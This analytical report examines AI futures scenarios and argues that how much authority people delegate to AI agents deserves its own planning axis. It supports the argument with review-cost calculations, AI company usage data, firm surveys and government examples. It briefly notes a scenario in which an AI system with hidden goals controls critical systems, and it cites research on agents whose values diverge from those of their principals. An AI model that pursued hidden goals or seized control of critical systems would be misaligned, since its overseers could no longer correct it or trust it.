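The "Big AI" scenario assumes that agents are very capable but not perfectly reliable, so people still oversee them. In one ending, users delegate whole jobs to agents, such as managing a hiring process or negotiating a contract. In the other, five American companies dominate the market and use AI to manage their own legal reviews, personnel and product strategy. When American firms begin to pause their European operations in a dispute over regulation, Europe struggles to keep essential digital services running.

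That last problem is one of reversibility, since Europeans cannot take the work back in time. But the scenario presents it as a result of market concentration, so a European government reading it would probably conclude that it needs European AI suppliers. The government might not think to check whether its payroll office could get through a month without any AI.

### Autonomy as part of adoption

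The Government Office for Science comes closer to treating delegation as an uncertainty. It builds its 2026 scenarios from six critical uncertainties: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Adoption includes how much autonomy people will grant to AI, which the report's evidence annex calls "a key uncertainty" and distinguishes from what AI can do by itself.

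The annex includes data from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, which examined more than 1,000 public connectors that give AI systems access to outside tools and graded each on five levels of autonomy. From December 2024 to July 2025, new finance connectors increasingly let AI transfer assets and make trades rather than only read and analyse data.

Each uncertainty has a scale from 1 to 5, and on the adoption scale, autonomy and breadth of use rise together. At 1, people use AI regularly, but mostly for certain tasks and in certain sectors, and they place significant constraints on its autonomy. At 5, AI is everywhere in the economy and daily life and has significant access and autonomy. The scale therefore has no natural score for a country where everyone uses AI under close supervision, or for one where AI runs the power grid unsupervised but does little else.

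The table gives the scores for capability and adoption, with a summary of what the narratives say about human oversight.

| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | Agents often have limited autonomy, and workers check on them periodically. |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | Agents often have significant autonomy, and workers check on them periodically. |
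| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | People stay in the loop for most tasks. |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | People are out of the loop for most cognitive tasks. |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | People are out of the loop for most cognitive tasks and approve almost anything AI recommends. |

The adoption score doesn't measure depth of delegation. The Augmented Growth and Take-Off scenarios have the same score, but people stay in the loop in Augmented Growth and leave it in Take-Off, where an AI system with hidden goals also controls critical systems.

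Open Frontier's adoption score has a similar problem, because it doesn't show how much authority agents have. Adoption is fairly narrow in this scenario. Technology, finance, professional services and life sciences adopt quickly, while many other organisations are slow to adapt. Within the fast sectors, though, agents often have considerable authority, perhaps level 3 on the five-step scale. Adoption is broader in Augmented Growth, but organisations limit what agents may do. If breadth and depth had separate five-point scales, a combined score of 3 could mean 2 for breadth and 4 for depth, or the reverse. Open Frontier scores lower than Augmented Growth on adoption even though its agents may well have more authority where people use them.

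Across the five scenarios, the correlation between capability and adoption is about 0.67, where 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line. This figure reflects how the Government Office for Science designed its set and is not an estimate of how the two are related in the world. The set leaves out the two combinations that would separate them most clearly, capability 5 with adoption 1 and capability 1 with adoption 5.

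Six scales with five scores each allow 15,625 combinations, so any set of five scenarios must leave out nearly all of them. The absence of these two is therefore not a serious fault in itself. But they are missing at least partly because the scenarios, in the report's words, "generally assume that higher capability is likely to drive higher adoption". The report's reason is that more reliable AI has more uses and earns more trust. It adds that high capability could coexist with low adoption if access is tightly constrained, or if organisational, legal and cultural barriers persist, but none of the five narratives explores that case.

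A future with capability 5 and adoption 1 is less extreme than it sounds, because the scores are relative to what is plausible for 2030, and even a 1 on adoption means that people use AI widely. In that future, expert-level AI would be in common use, but people would keep it under close control.

The set contains one good comparison of scenarios with the same AI capability but different levels of delegation. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 on capability and describe what AI can do in almost identical terms, yet people stay in the loop only in the first. However, the other five scores also differ between the two scenarios; global cooperation, for example, is 5 in Augmented Growth and 1 in Transformation Economy. If a policy works in Augmented Growth and fails in Transformation Economy, a planner can't tell whether the loss of human oversight was the reason.

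Readers also have to search for the passages on delegation. The main account of people withdrawing from decisions appears under labour displacement, where Transformation Economy describes managers overriding AI "less and less". This gradually erodes human influence over decisions, and could happen even if every manager kept their job.

Military delegation appears under the heading of global cooperation. In Open Frontier, people remain in the loop in warfare, but many target selection processes that used to take hours now take seconds. An officer with a few seconds to approve a target may be in the loop formally but have very little real authority. Take-Off's account of AI gaining control of critical systems appears under security. A planner who wants to know who makes the decisions in a given future must piece the answer together from at least four headings.

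In its 2023 scenarios, the Government Office for Science treated labour displacement as part of adoption. In 2026 it gave displacement its own scale to avoid conflating how widely people use AI with how AI affects jobs. The same reasoning supports giving autonomy its own scale, since how widely people use AI is also different from how much they let it decide.

Britain's health department adapted the scenarios for its own planning and treated high capability as a given, because its strategic question was how the health and care system would deploy and govern advanced AI. It redefined adoption as the depth of AI's integration into the system, and asked whether adoption would lock the system into particular platforms. Lock-in is closely related to reversibility, although a hospital could leave one supplier's platform and still be unable to do the work without AI.

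The department's choice suggests that some planners find an axis about deployment more useful than one about capability. A drawback of the choice was that it excluded futures where hospitals give wide authority to mediocre AI, because the department used only the three scenarios with capability scores of 3 or more.

### Autonomy as part of capability

The published design closest to a grid of capability against delegation is *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI*, from Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). It plots the capability of AI agents against the extent of their adoption. The ICO chose variables that could plausibly turn out high or low and that would matter a great deal for information rights and regulation.

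The ICO's scenarios cover all four combinations of high and low capability and adoption. Capability and adoption match in two of them. In the other two, "Agents in waiting" has capable agents that see little use, and "Just good enough to be everywhere" has limited agents that are widely used. The ICO evidently did not think that capability determines adoption.

Neither the adoption axis nor the capability axis measures delegation. Adoption means how much of society uses agents, which is breadth rather than depth. Capability combines autonomy with reliability, alignment, the ability to work across different tasks and several other components. The ICO accepts that these may not improve together but considers the combined measure good enough for its purposes.

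The ICO's definition of capability is awkward because it covers a whole agentic system, including the controls around it. Some people the ICO consulted said that an organisation's choices when it installs a system can affect what the system is capable of. If a bank bought a powerful agent but only let it read accounts, the agent could count as less capable under this definition. If the bank then lifted the restriction, the agent's "capability" would rise without any technical progress.

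Using a single axis for what an agent can do and what it is allowed to do probably does little harm to a data-protection regulator, which handles complaints about systems as deployed. It matters more to a financial regulator preparing for several banks to lift restrictions on their agents at once. That regulator needs separate axes for what the agents could do and what the banks permit.

### Merged and missing axes

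In an essay on AI and jobs, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly considered a grid of capability against adoption, but combined the two into one axis, the "scale and size of impact". This axis covers both how good AI gets and how fast the economy reorganises around it. His second axis is whether companies mainly use AI to do existing work more cheaply or to do more.

He merged the two because "Deployment, not capability, seems to be the limiting factor". He cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that current technology could in theory automate about 57 per cent of American working hours, and contrasts it with an analysis by Yale's Budget Lab that found no massive shift of workers between occupations. This evidence seems to support the opposite conclusion, because if capability is far ahead of deployment, the two are moving separately and a planner should track both.

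A simple calculation shows what the merged axis hides. Suppose that impact is the share of work AI could do multiplied by the share of that work people actually give it. In one economy, AI could do 80 per cent of the work and people give it a quarter of that. In another, AI could do 25 per cent and people give it four-fifths of that. The impact is the same:

0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20

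In the first economy, a change in the law or in managers' confidence could quadruple the impact without new technology. In the second, the impact could rise by only a quarter until AI improves. A government planning unemployment insurance would want to know which economy it had. O'Reilly asks what workers and companies should do across a range of possible impacts, so the merger weakens his argument less than it would weaken a government's plan.

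Other sets pair capability with a different factor. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines AI advancement with the development of workers' skills. A skilled workforce might delegate more authority to agents because it knows how to supervise them, or less because it can do the work well itself.

The morphological study by Kilian and colleagues has a long list of factors, including capability, the speed of progress, race dynamics, governance and the type of developer, but none for how much authority people give to AI. Delegation appears instead in the definitions of a factor for the most serious kind of threat, which can be misuse, accidents or structural change. In the accident option, people have given AI more control over decisions, so failures do more harm. In the structural option, AI's growing role in decisions gradually changes how society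 works. These definitions make it hard for a planner to describe a future where people delegate a great deal and misuse is still the main danger, or where extensive delegation goes well.

### The case for starting with capability

Many planners start with capability for good reasons. The same capability scenarios can serve different countries, since a ministry in Seoul and one in Lisbon can often buy the same AI models. Both can therefore use the OECD's four futures. How much authority an agent has in a benefits office depends on each country's laws and institutions, and one set of scenarios could hardly cover them all. The nine scales also let a reader compare any two of the OECD's futures point by point, which is much harder with stories about how people work.

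Capability is also easier to measure than depth of delegation. Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated from data on the length of tasks that AI completes. The Centre for Future Generations included yearly figures in its scenarios for the largest training run and for performance on a benchmark of AI research tasks. It used the scenario *AI 2027* as one check on the upper limit for the training run. Nobody has a comparable series for depth of delegation. The AI Security Institute's study of connectors is a start, but it graded what the tools make possible rather than what users allow them to do. A bank may install a connector that can make trades and still require a trader to approve each one.

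Planners can also project only AI capabilities and leave it to others to build full scenarios from them. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* offers three projections that differ in the speed of capability growth. It states that they are not full scenarios because capability is only one driver of what happens. This limited scope causes problems mainly when readers mistake such projections for full scenarios and assume that a given level of AI capability implies a given amount of human control.

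A more serious objection to a delegation axis is that the planner's own government will often decide how much to delegate. The Government Office for Science leaves British government policy out of its scenarios so that departments can use them to test policies. If a scenario already had AI ruling on disability claims, the welfare department couldn't use it to test whether AI should rule on them, so delegation shouldn't be an axis in that case.

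The objection holds only for the functions a government controls, and most delegation happens outside them. A British minister can decide whether an agent rules on disability claims, but has much less say over how far banks let agents approve loans, and almost none over whether a foreign army lets agents choose targets.

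## Why equally capable systems are given different authority

Two banks can buy the same model and reasonably set very different limits on the size of loans it can approve. Checking an agent's work costs money, and whether it is worth doing depends on the bank as well as the agent. A simple calculation shows which factors matter besides capability. Data from AI companies and surveys of firms then give some idea of how much organisations differ in the authority they give agents, although few of these sources compare organisations using the same model.

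### When a human check pays for itself

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in a share *e* of its actions, and each mistake costs the organisation *L*. Reviewing an action costs *c*, and the reviewer catches a share *q* of the mistakes. On average, a review prevents a loss of *e* × *q* × *L*. Dropping the review therefore saves money when

*e* × *q* × *L* < *c*

or, put another way, when *L* is below a threshold of *c* / (*e* × *q*).

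For example, a hospital's agent might get 2 per cent of its payments wrong and lose the whole sum each time. A clerk catches 80 per cent of the mistakes, and each review costs $5. The threshold is

$5 / (0.02 × 0.8) = $312.50

Reviewing a $50 refund prevents an average loss of 80 cents, so the hospital should let the agent send it. The clerk should check a $5,000 payment, because reviewing it prevents an average loss of $80. On the five-step scale, the same agent belongs at level 3 for refunds and level 1 for large payments.

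Improving the agent raises the threshold, but slowly compared with the range of sums a hospital pays. Halving the error rate to 1 per cent only doubles the threshold, to $625. The error rate would have to fall to 0.125 per cent, a sixteenth of its original level, before the $5,000 payment could go unreviewed. For a $1 million payment, it would have to fall to about six errors per million.

Ten halvings of the error rate would raise the threshold to $320,000. That would take about three years if error rates halved as often as METR's time horizon doubles. Capability could therefore greatly affect how delegation changes over several years, even if it explains little of the difference between two organisations today.

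The cost of a review depends largely on wages. If a review costs $1, the hospital should check every payment above $62.50, but if it costs $25, the hospital should check only those above $1,562.50. Hospitals in countries with different wages could therefore reasonably give the same agent different authority over the same payments.

A careless clerk who catches only 20 per cent of mistakes also raises the threshold, from $312.50 to $1,250, though the agent is no better than before. (In one test by Anthropic, paid reviewers caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, which would put the threshold at about $1,840.) The hospital could instead use a reviewer who costs $20 and catches 80 per cent of mistakes. The threshold would still be $1,250, but on a $5,000 payment she would save the hospital $60 after costs, compared with $15 for the careless clerk.

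Interviews with software practitioners broadly fit this reasoning. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that their oversight of agents changed with risk, task complexity, trust and time pressure. Risk corresponds to *L*, complexity and trust affect the error rate people expect, and time pressure makes it harder to spare time for each review.

### Liability and shared mistakes

This calculation includes only the loss to whoever decides on the review, which may be much smaller than the total loss. If the hospital's bank refunds 95 per cent of any mistaken payment, a $5,000 mistake costs the hospital only $250, and the hospital can stop checking. But if a regulator fines hospitals $20,000 for sending a patient's refund and treatment details to the wrong person, even a $50 refund needs a check.

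Liability makes delegation hard to predict, as well as making it vary. A planner can predict the size of a hospital's payments in 2030 fairly well, but it is much harder to predict who will have to pay for an agent's mistakes by then, and a single court ruling could change that for a whole country.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, but copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Suppose agents send 10,000 refunds of $50 with a 2 per cent error rate. If the mistakes are independent, about 200 refunds go wrong and the loss is usually between $8,600 and $11,400. If the agents always succeed or fail together, there is a 98 per cent chance of no loss and a 2 per cent chance of losing $500,000. The average loss is $10,000 in both cases, so the threshold is the same. But a small hospital that can absorb a $10,000 loss every month might not survive a single loss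 of $500,000.

Shared mistakes are often easier to detect, though. If all 10,000 refunds are wrong, a clerk who checks five, with an 80 per cent chance of catching each mistake, has about a 1-in-3,000 chance of missing the problem. Those five reviews cost $25, while reviewing every refund would cost $50,000. A hospital worried about shared mistakes should therefore spot-check a batch before paying the refunds, rather than approve each one. This works less well for a subtle fault, because a clerk who misses it once will probably miss it all five times.

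When several banks use the same model, they may all make the same mistake on the same day. Each bank considers only its own losses when it decides how much to check. A regulator who considers the damage to the whole financial system would want more checking than any one bank would choose.

### Accuracy, alignment and reach

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent, though imperfect, shares the hospital's goals. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of shared goals. It considers three properties of an agent: how accurate its beliefs are, how well its values align with those of the person delegating, and its reach, meaning which decisions and options are open to it.

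They distinguish delegating a particular kind of decision from universal delegation, which means being willing to let the agent decide anything at all. Even when the person and the agent have the same values, universal delegation is rational only if she totally trusts its beliefs. For any quantity *X* and any amount *t*, the condition is

E[*X* | the agent expects *X* to be at least *t*] ≥ *t*

where E is her own expectation. In other words, on learning that the agent expects a profit of at least $1 million, she must expect at least $1 million too, and the same must hold for every other quantity. If their values may differ, she must also come to share the agent's preferences between actions once she learns what it believes and wants. Few people could honestly say this of a colleague, let alone a machine.

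Delegating one kind of decision is much less demanding. In an example from the paper, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. By herself, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob knows more because he sees one of the two values not in the box.

If Bob wants what Alice wants, he leaves the box closed only when he sees the 8, because the other two values average −1. Alice then gets 2.33 on average, so she should let him decide. In the paper's version, Bob's interests differ from hers. He is equally likely to value opening the box at 4 more or 3 less than she does. Letting him decide would lower Alice's average to about 1.92, so she should decide for herself, even though Bob has the same information as before.

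Reach can matter even when beliefs and values are identical. In another example, Alice can choose from three boxes, and Bob can choose from the same three plus two better ones. If each picks at random, Alice's box is worth 0.67 on average and Bob's is worth 1.90. A purchasing agent that requests quotes from 500 suppliers overnight will find offers that no human buyer would have seen, but also more frauds. A hospital with a long contract with one supplier would not benefit from the same agent's wider search.

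The paper's main conclusion is sound, but its scoring method is less reliable because it counts each missed gain twice, as an error and as a gain not made. In a third example, Bob charges a $50 fee and the scores favour delegating to him, but his information is worth at most about $29 to Alice, so she would lose money on average. Comparing average payoffs, as in the figures above, avoids this problem.

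This assumes that Alice knows how good Bob is. Herrmann and colleagues point out that people can learn this by trial and error, but that this becomes less practical as the stakes rise. It also takes longer when there is less work to observe. A hospital would have to see about 2,400 payments in a row without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that its agent's error rate is below the 0.125 per cent needed for unreviewed $5,000 payments. A hospital that makes 200 such payments a day could see that many in 12 days, but a clinic that makes ten a month would need 20 years, unless it trusted another organisation's records.

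### Why the better AI may not get the authority

In the model by Athey, Bryan and Gans, people put in less effort when an AI is reliable or has the final say. The employer therefore has to consider what the person and the AI will find out together, not only which of them knows more.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose an AI identifies the best option 60 per cent of the time. If the employee has the final say, she investigates and identifies it by herself half the time, and otherwise accepts the AI's suggestion. If the AI has the final say, she bothers less and succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, which helps only when the AI has found nothing. The chances that they choose the best option are

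employee decides: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80

AI decides: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68

The employer should leave the decision to the employee, even though the AI knows more than she does. If the employer then buys an AI that succeeds 75 per cent of the time, and the employee, who still has the final say, responds by making less effort, so her own success rate falls to 10 per cent, together they choose the best option 77.5 per cent of the time. This is slightly less often than with the weaker AI. Athey, Bryan and Gans show that an employer who needs the employee's effort is more likely to let her decide, and has less reason to invest in a reliable AI.

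This argument applies only where human effort improves the decision. An accounts clerk who investigates a routine invoice more thoroughly will probably learn nothing useful, while a doctor who investigates an unusual symptom may save a life. The same AI could sensibly have the final say on the invoice but only advise on the symptom.

### Anthropic's usage data

These arguments show that organisations with equally capable agents could have good reasons to delegate differently. Some of the most detailed data on whether they do so in practice come from Anthropic, which sells agents and so has a commercial interest in people trusting them.

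Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sources. One is Claude Code, the company's coding agent, whose sessions researchers can follow from start to finish. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from software that thousands of customers have built on Anthropic's models. The tool calls cover many more kinds of work, but researchers can only examine each one in isolation. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the data themselves, so they had Claude classify it.

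In Claude Code, the researchers measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, which Anthropic suggests was partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

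The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that capability was not the only cause. This is good evidence that users don't immediately give a model all the autonomy it can handle, but weaker evidence against a delayed effect of capability. If users take several weeks to learn what a new model can do, and each does so at a different time, a rise caused entirely by better models would also look smooth.

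Delegation also rose with experience. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among those with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9 per cent of turns rather than 5 per cent. They seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. But the default setting required approval, so some newcomers may not have changed it yet. People who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to keep using it for 750 sessions.

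Of the tool calls from customers' software, 73 per cent appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. The 73 per cent is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. Both figures count calls rather than decisions, so an agent that edits a file 100 times counts 100 times as much as one that makes a single large payment.

Humans were involved in 67 per cent of calls for complex tasks, compared with 87 per cent for the simplest ones. This may be because complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step takes longer. Even if agents make more mistakes on complex tasks, which would be a reason to involve humans more, the extra review time may outweigh the extra mistakes.

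### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that users give models less autonomy than the models can handle. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 per cent success rate, while the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code's working time was about 42 minutes.

The comparison proves little, as Anthropic itself warns. Anthropic's figure measures how long the agent worked, while METR's measures how long the tasks take a person. If an agent works seven times as fast as a person, 42 minutes of its time equals 4.9 hours of human work, and the gap disappears. The conditions also differ. METR's tasks have no real consequences and nobody interrupts the agent, while Claude Code may stop early because it has a question or its user has changed the plan.

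In the study's data on Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic released better models during those months, so the staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct. This makes the data weaker evidence of an overhang than if Claude had stayed the same.

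Agents may well be able to handle more autonomy than they are given, but this isn't necessarily a sign of excessive caution. A hospital that checks every $5,000 payment may be giving its agent less autonomy than it could handle and saving money by doing so.

### The same model in different hands

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, scoring how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in Anthropic's chat product and in Cowork, its agent for general office work. About two-thirds of this difference came from people delegating the same tasks more fully. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork, but one instruction in Claude Code.

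Claude Code users were also much more likely to use Opus, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which could have explained the difference. But among sessions that used the mid-range Sonnet model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher on the five-point scale. This difference is modest, and it may not come entirely from users' choices about authority. Claude Code gives the model more tools than a chat window does, so the complete system may be more capable even with the same model.

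Users' knowledge also affects how much authority they give a system. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people made, on average, about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. An instruction from an expert in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice.

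Part of that difference came from experts doing different work with different models. After the researchers adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up a five-point scale of expertise was associated with 9 per cent more actions. That compounds to about 41 per cent between novice and expert, far less than the unadjusted difference of 140 per cent. An expert may also give more precise instructions, so that the agent does more work without making more of the important decisions.

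A supplier can change its agents' authority without changing the model. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in August 2026 Anthropic removed the default requirement that users approve each action in new sessions on individual and team subscriptions. An automated check now blocks risky actions instead. Enterprise customers initially had to opt in, so the same models had different default authority depending on the customer's subscription. Capability still played a part, since Anthropic wanted to make it practical to leave newer models running for hours.

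Delegation can also fall while models improve. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), a study of a million conversations with Claude, found that the share in which users handed over a whole task with little discussion had risen from 27 to 39 per cent in eight months. Three months later, Anthropic (2026) reported that the share had fallen to 32 per cent. New features that made it easier to work with Claude on a document may have been one reason.

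Comparisons between countries suggest that delegation can be deeper where AI is less widely used. In a summary of the 2025 report, Anthropic notes that people in countries with less Claude use are more likely to have it automate their work. Differences in the kind of work may explain some of this, since early users in poorer countries tend to have specialised technical tasks.

OpenAI's data show an even wider spread, though on a less direct measure. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares use of Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work, with use of its chatbot, ChatGPT. In June 2026, Codex produced 99.8 per cent of the two products' combined text output for OpenAI's own staff, 63.3 per cent for other organisations and 16.5 per cent for individuals. The researchers argue that if use depended only on capability, it would be similar wherever the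 same model was available.

That argument is reasonable, but the figures measure which product people used, not how much they let it decide. Agents also produce far more text than chatbots. Codex produced about a sixth of the text, even though fewer than 1 per cent of active individual users had used it in the previous four weeks. OpenAI's staff are also an extreme comparison, because they build these systems and can use them without limit.

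The same company's data also provide the best evidence that capability does drive delegation. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that users moved to longer and harder tasks as Codex became better at working independently. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual Codex users who requested a task of more than eight human hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Longer tasks don't necessarily mean less checking, but they suggest that users adjust within months to what the technology can do. Delegation can therefore rise with capability over time and still differ widely between users at any given time.

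In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 software developers in August and September 2026 how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 per cent of the variance in the answers, while differences between activities accounted for 2.1 per cent. The remaining 70.3 per cent had other causes, including measurement error and differences in how each developer varied autonomy between activities.

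Wu and colleagues didn't hold the model fixed, so some developers may have delegated more because they had better agents. Their volunteers also weren't a representative sample. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where mistakes do the most harm, reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types of action in the survey. This goes against the threshold calculation, which shows when a review is worthwhile but which people evidently don't always follow.

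### What firms report

Surveys of firms give very different answers. In May 2026 PYMNTS, a payments news and research company, surveyed 60 technology executives at American firms with revenue of at least $1 billion. Its report, *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), found that all the wholesalers, 90 per cent of retailers and 85 per cent of construction firms limited agents to looking up information. No firm fully allowed agents to act autonomously.

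*87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. For each of five types of AI, between 54 and 59 per cent said their systems could act within defined rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. The chief executive of Avanade, a consultancy that sells AI services, comments on the results.

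Both surveys could be accurate, because they asked about different things. PYMNTS asked what access firms gave to AI agents. Vanson Bourne's categories included process automation and predictive analytics, so a program that forwards invoices under fixed rules could count as AI acting without review. PYMNTS also had a small sample. If its three industries were about equally represented, the 5 per cent of retailers that let agents act with human approval amounted to one firm.

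The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed readers and panel members in July and August 2026 and found what looked like a sudden loss of confidence in agents (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). It asked whether firms let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone. Among firms that used autonomous agents, the share that did so or were preparing to within a year fell from 75 to 56 per cent. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

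Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall between July and August. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at firms with autonomous agents. If July's sample was similar in size and both were random, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 12 percentage points. People with the final say over AI purchases made up a larger share of the August sample, but they were keener on unreviewed changes than other respondents, so this should have raised the overall figure. Among these buyers alone, the figure fell from 88 to 61 per cent.

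But the fall is weak evidence of a change in actual delegation across the economy. The samples weren't random. Different people chose to answer each time, and they may have come from different industries or had different experiences with agents. Reported use of OpenAI's tools for testing AI systems also rose from 31 to 59 per cent in the same month, and it's hard to believe that so many large firms adopted them that quickly. The headline figure also combines what firms do with what they plan to do, and firms can quickly drop their plans.

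The split within the August sample is more informative than the change since July. Among firms with autonomous agents, 32 per cent already allowed some unreviewed changes and 42 per cent expected to keep human review. These firms could buy broadly the same models at the same time. But they may have maintained different kinds of software, so the survey shows that delegation varied, but not how much it would vary among firms doing the same work.

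### A better test of independence

A stronger study would compare organisations in different countries that use the same version of a model for the same function, such as paying suppliers. Researchers would record how much real authority each organisation gives the agent, how often the agent makes mistakes, what a review costs and who pays when something goes wrong. If nearly all the organisations gave the agent the same level of authority, capability would probably be determining delegation. If the levels varied, researchers would then test how much of the variation is explained by error rates, review costs and who pays for failures.

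That second step matters because a scenario axis has to be hard to predict. Delegation would not need its own axis if payment size and local wages explained nearly all the variation in it. The case for an axis would be stronger if much of the variation remained unexplained, or if liability law had a strong effect and nobody could predict how that law would change.

AI companies could do part of this study with data they already have. They know which model a customer uses and often which country the customer is in, and could publish the share of comparable actions that agents take without human involvement. But their data can miss some of that involvement. A payment that seems fully automated in Anthropic's data might wait in a bank's own software until a clerk releases it.

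Researchers should also follow the same organisations through several model releases to see whether the more cautious ones catch up with the others, as they should if capability determines delegation after a delay. Anthropic has made a similar comparison for breadth of use. Between August and November 2025, differences in Claude use per person between American states narrowed quickly enough to disappear within two to five years if the trend continued, but differences between countries showed no sign of narrowing. If depth of delegation followed the American pattern, a separate axis for it would be useful mainly in short-term scenarios. If it followed the international pattern, countries with the same models could remain at different levels of delegation well beyond 2030.

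## Delegation in government and the military

Most of the evidence on how much people delegate to AI agents comes from firms, which can usually change what an agent is allowed to do whenever that saves money. A benefits office has less freedom because it may have to defend any of its rulings in court. An army has to consider what the enemy will do while an officer checks the agent's work. Firms, government offices and armed forces in the same country could therefore delegate to very different depths, even if they all use the same model.

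### Costs, courts and enemies

For a hospital's payments, a review is worthwhile if the average loss it prevents (*e* × *q* × *L*) exceeds its cost (*c*). This ignores the cost of delay, which is small for a payment that can wait an hour. In combat, delay may cost more than anything else. If *D* is the average loss from waiting for a review, it makes sense to drop the review when

*e* × *q* × *L* < *c* + *D*

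Suppose a warship's defence system mistakes an airliner for a missile in one of every 1,000 engagements, and a human check would catch 80 per cent of these mistakes. If each mistake costs $500 million, crudely counting both the aircraft and its passengers, the check prevents an average loss of $400,000. In wartime, the ten seconds it takes might raise the chance of losing a $2 billion ship by a tenth of a percentage point, an average loss of $2 million, so the captain should let the system fire without the check. In peacetime, if real attacks are a thousand times rarer, the delay costs only $2,000 on average and the captain should keep the check. How much authority the same system gets therefore depends on the threat from an enemy, which can change within a day.

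Delay usually matters less in a benefits office, but the office decides whether to review a ruling, while the claimant bears most of the loss from a wrong one. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 3 per cent of claims, each worth $8,000, and a review costs $12 and catches 80 per cent of the mistakes. Each review saves claimants $192 on average. But if only one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals, and an appeal costs the office $1,500, each review saves the office an average of $3.60. That is less than the review costs, so an office that considered only its own budget would stop reviewing.

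Legislators often require a human decision or a right of appeal, and these requirements don't loosen as the agent gets better. Halving the agent's error rate would change how a hospital handles its payments, but a benefits office still couldn't remove a human whom the law requires.

### Announced targets and working systems

The United Arab Emirates aims to convert half of all government operations, services and tasks to agentic AI within two years, according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), an August news agency report on a launch workshop for more than 100 federal officials. This target is unusually ambitious. In October, The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026) described a programme to assess hundreds of possible uses across 33 government bodies. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners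 to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by late November the cabinet had approved a strategy and 17 partners, including Microsoft and IBM, had joined FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries can build and run agents.

All of this is preparation. The target measures how widely agents are used, so the government could meet it with agents that only draft letters. One official described the project as "Human leads, AI enables", which would fit level 0 or 1 on the five-step scale.

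Albania seemed to go much further in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and announced that it would take over public tenders. The government has since described a more modest role. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, an official account of a new procurement model, states that technology will support every stage but people will make the decisions. In it, Rama says that work on the new electronic system is ready to begin, and that Diella "is being prepared" to help with technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids. It would also collect bidders' records from more than 40 public registers, so that they no longer have to do so themselves.

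According to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. For now, Diella has a minister's title but at most level 0 authority over tenders. If it begins to score bids, whoever writes the scoring rules will have much of the real authority. That could be a problem, since 24 ore's *OCCRP*, a report on the work of a network of investigative journalists, says the agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders.

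Britain has smaller systems in use. Civil servants have used Consult since 2025 to sort responses to public consultations into themes, which officials check. In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to build and pilot an assistant for its GOV.UK website, starting with help for jobseekers. Both are at level 0, because they inform a person who decides what to do.

In January 2026 Medicare, the US federal health insurance scheme for older people, began a trial called WISeR in six states. Contractors use AI to help judge whether certain treatments meet Medicare's rules before it pays for them. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse, so refusals are at level 1 on paper. Approvals have no such requirement, so they could be at level 3.

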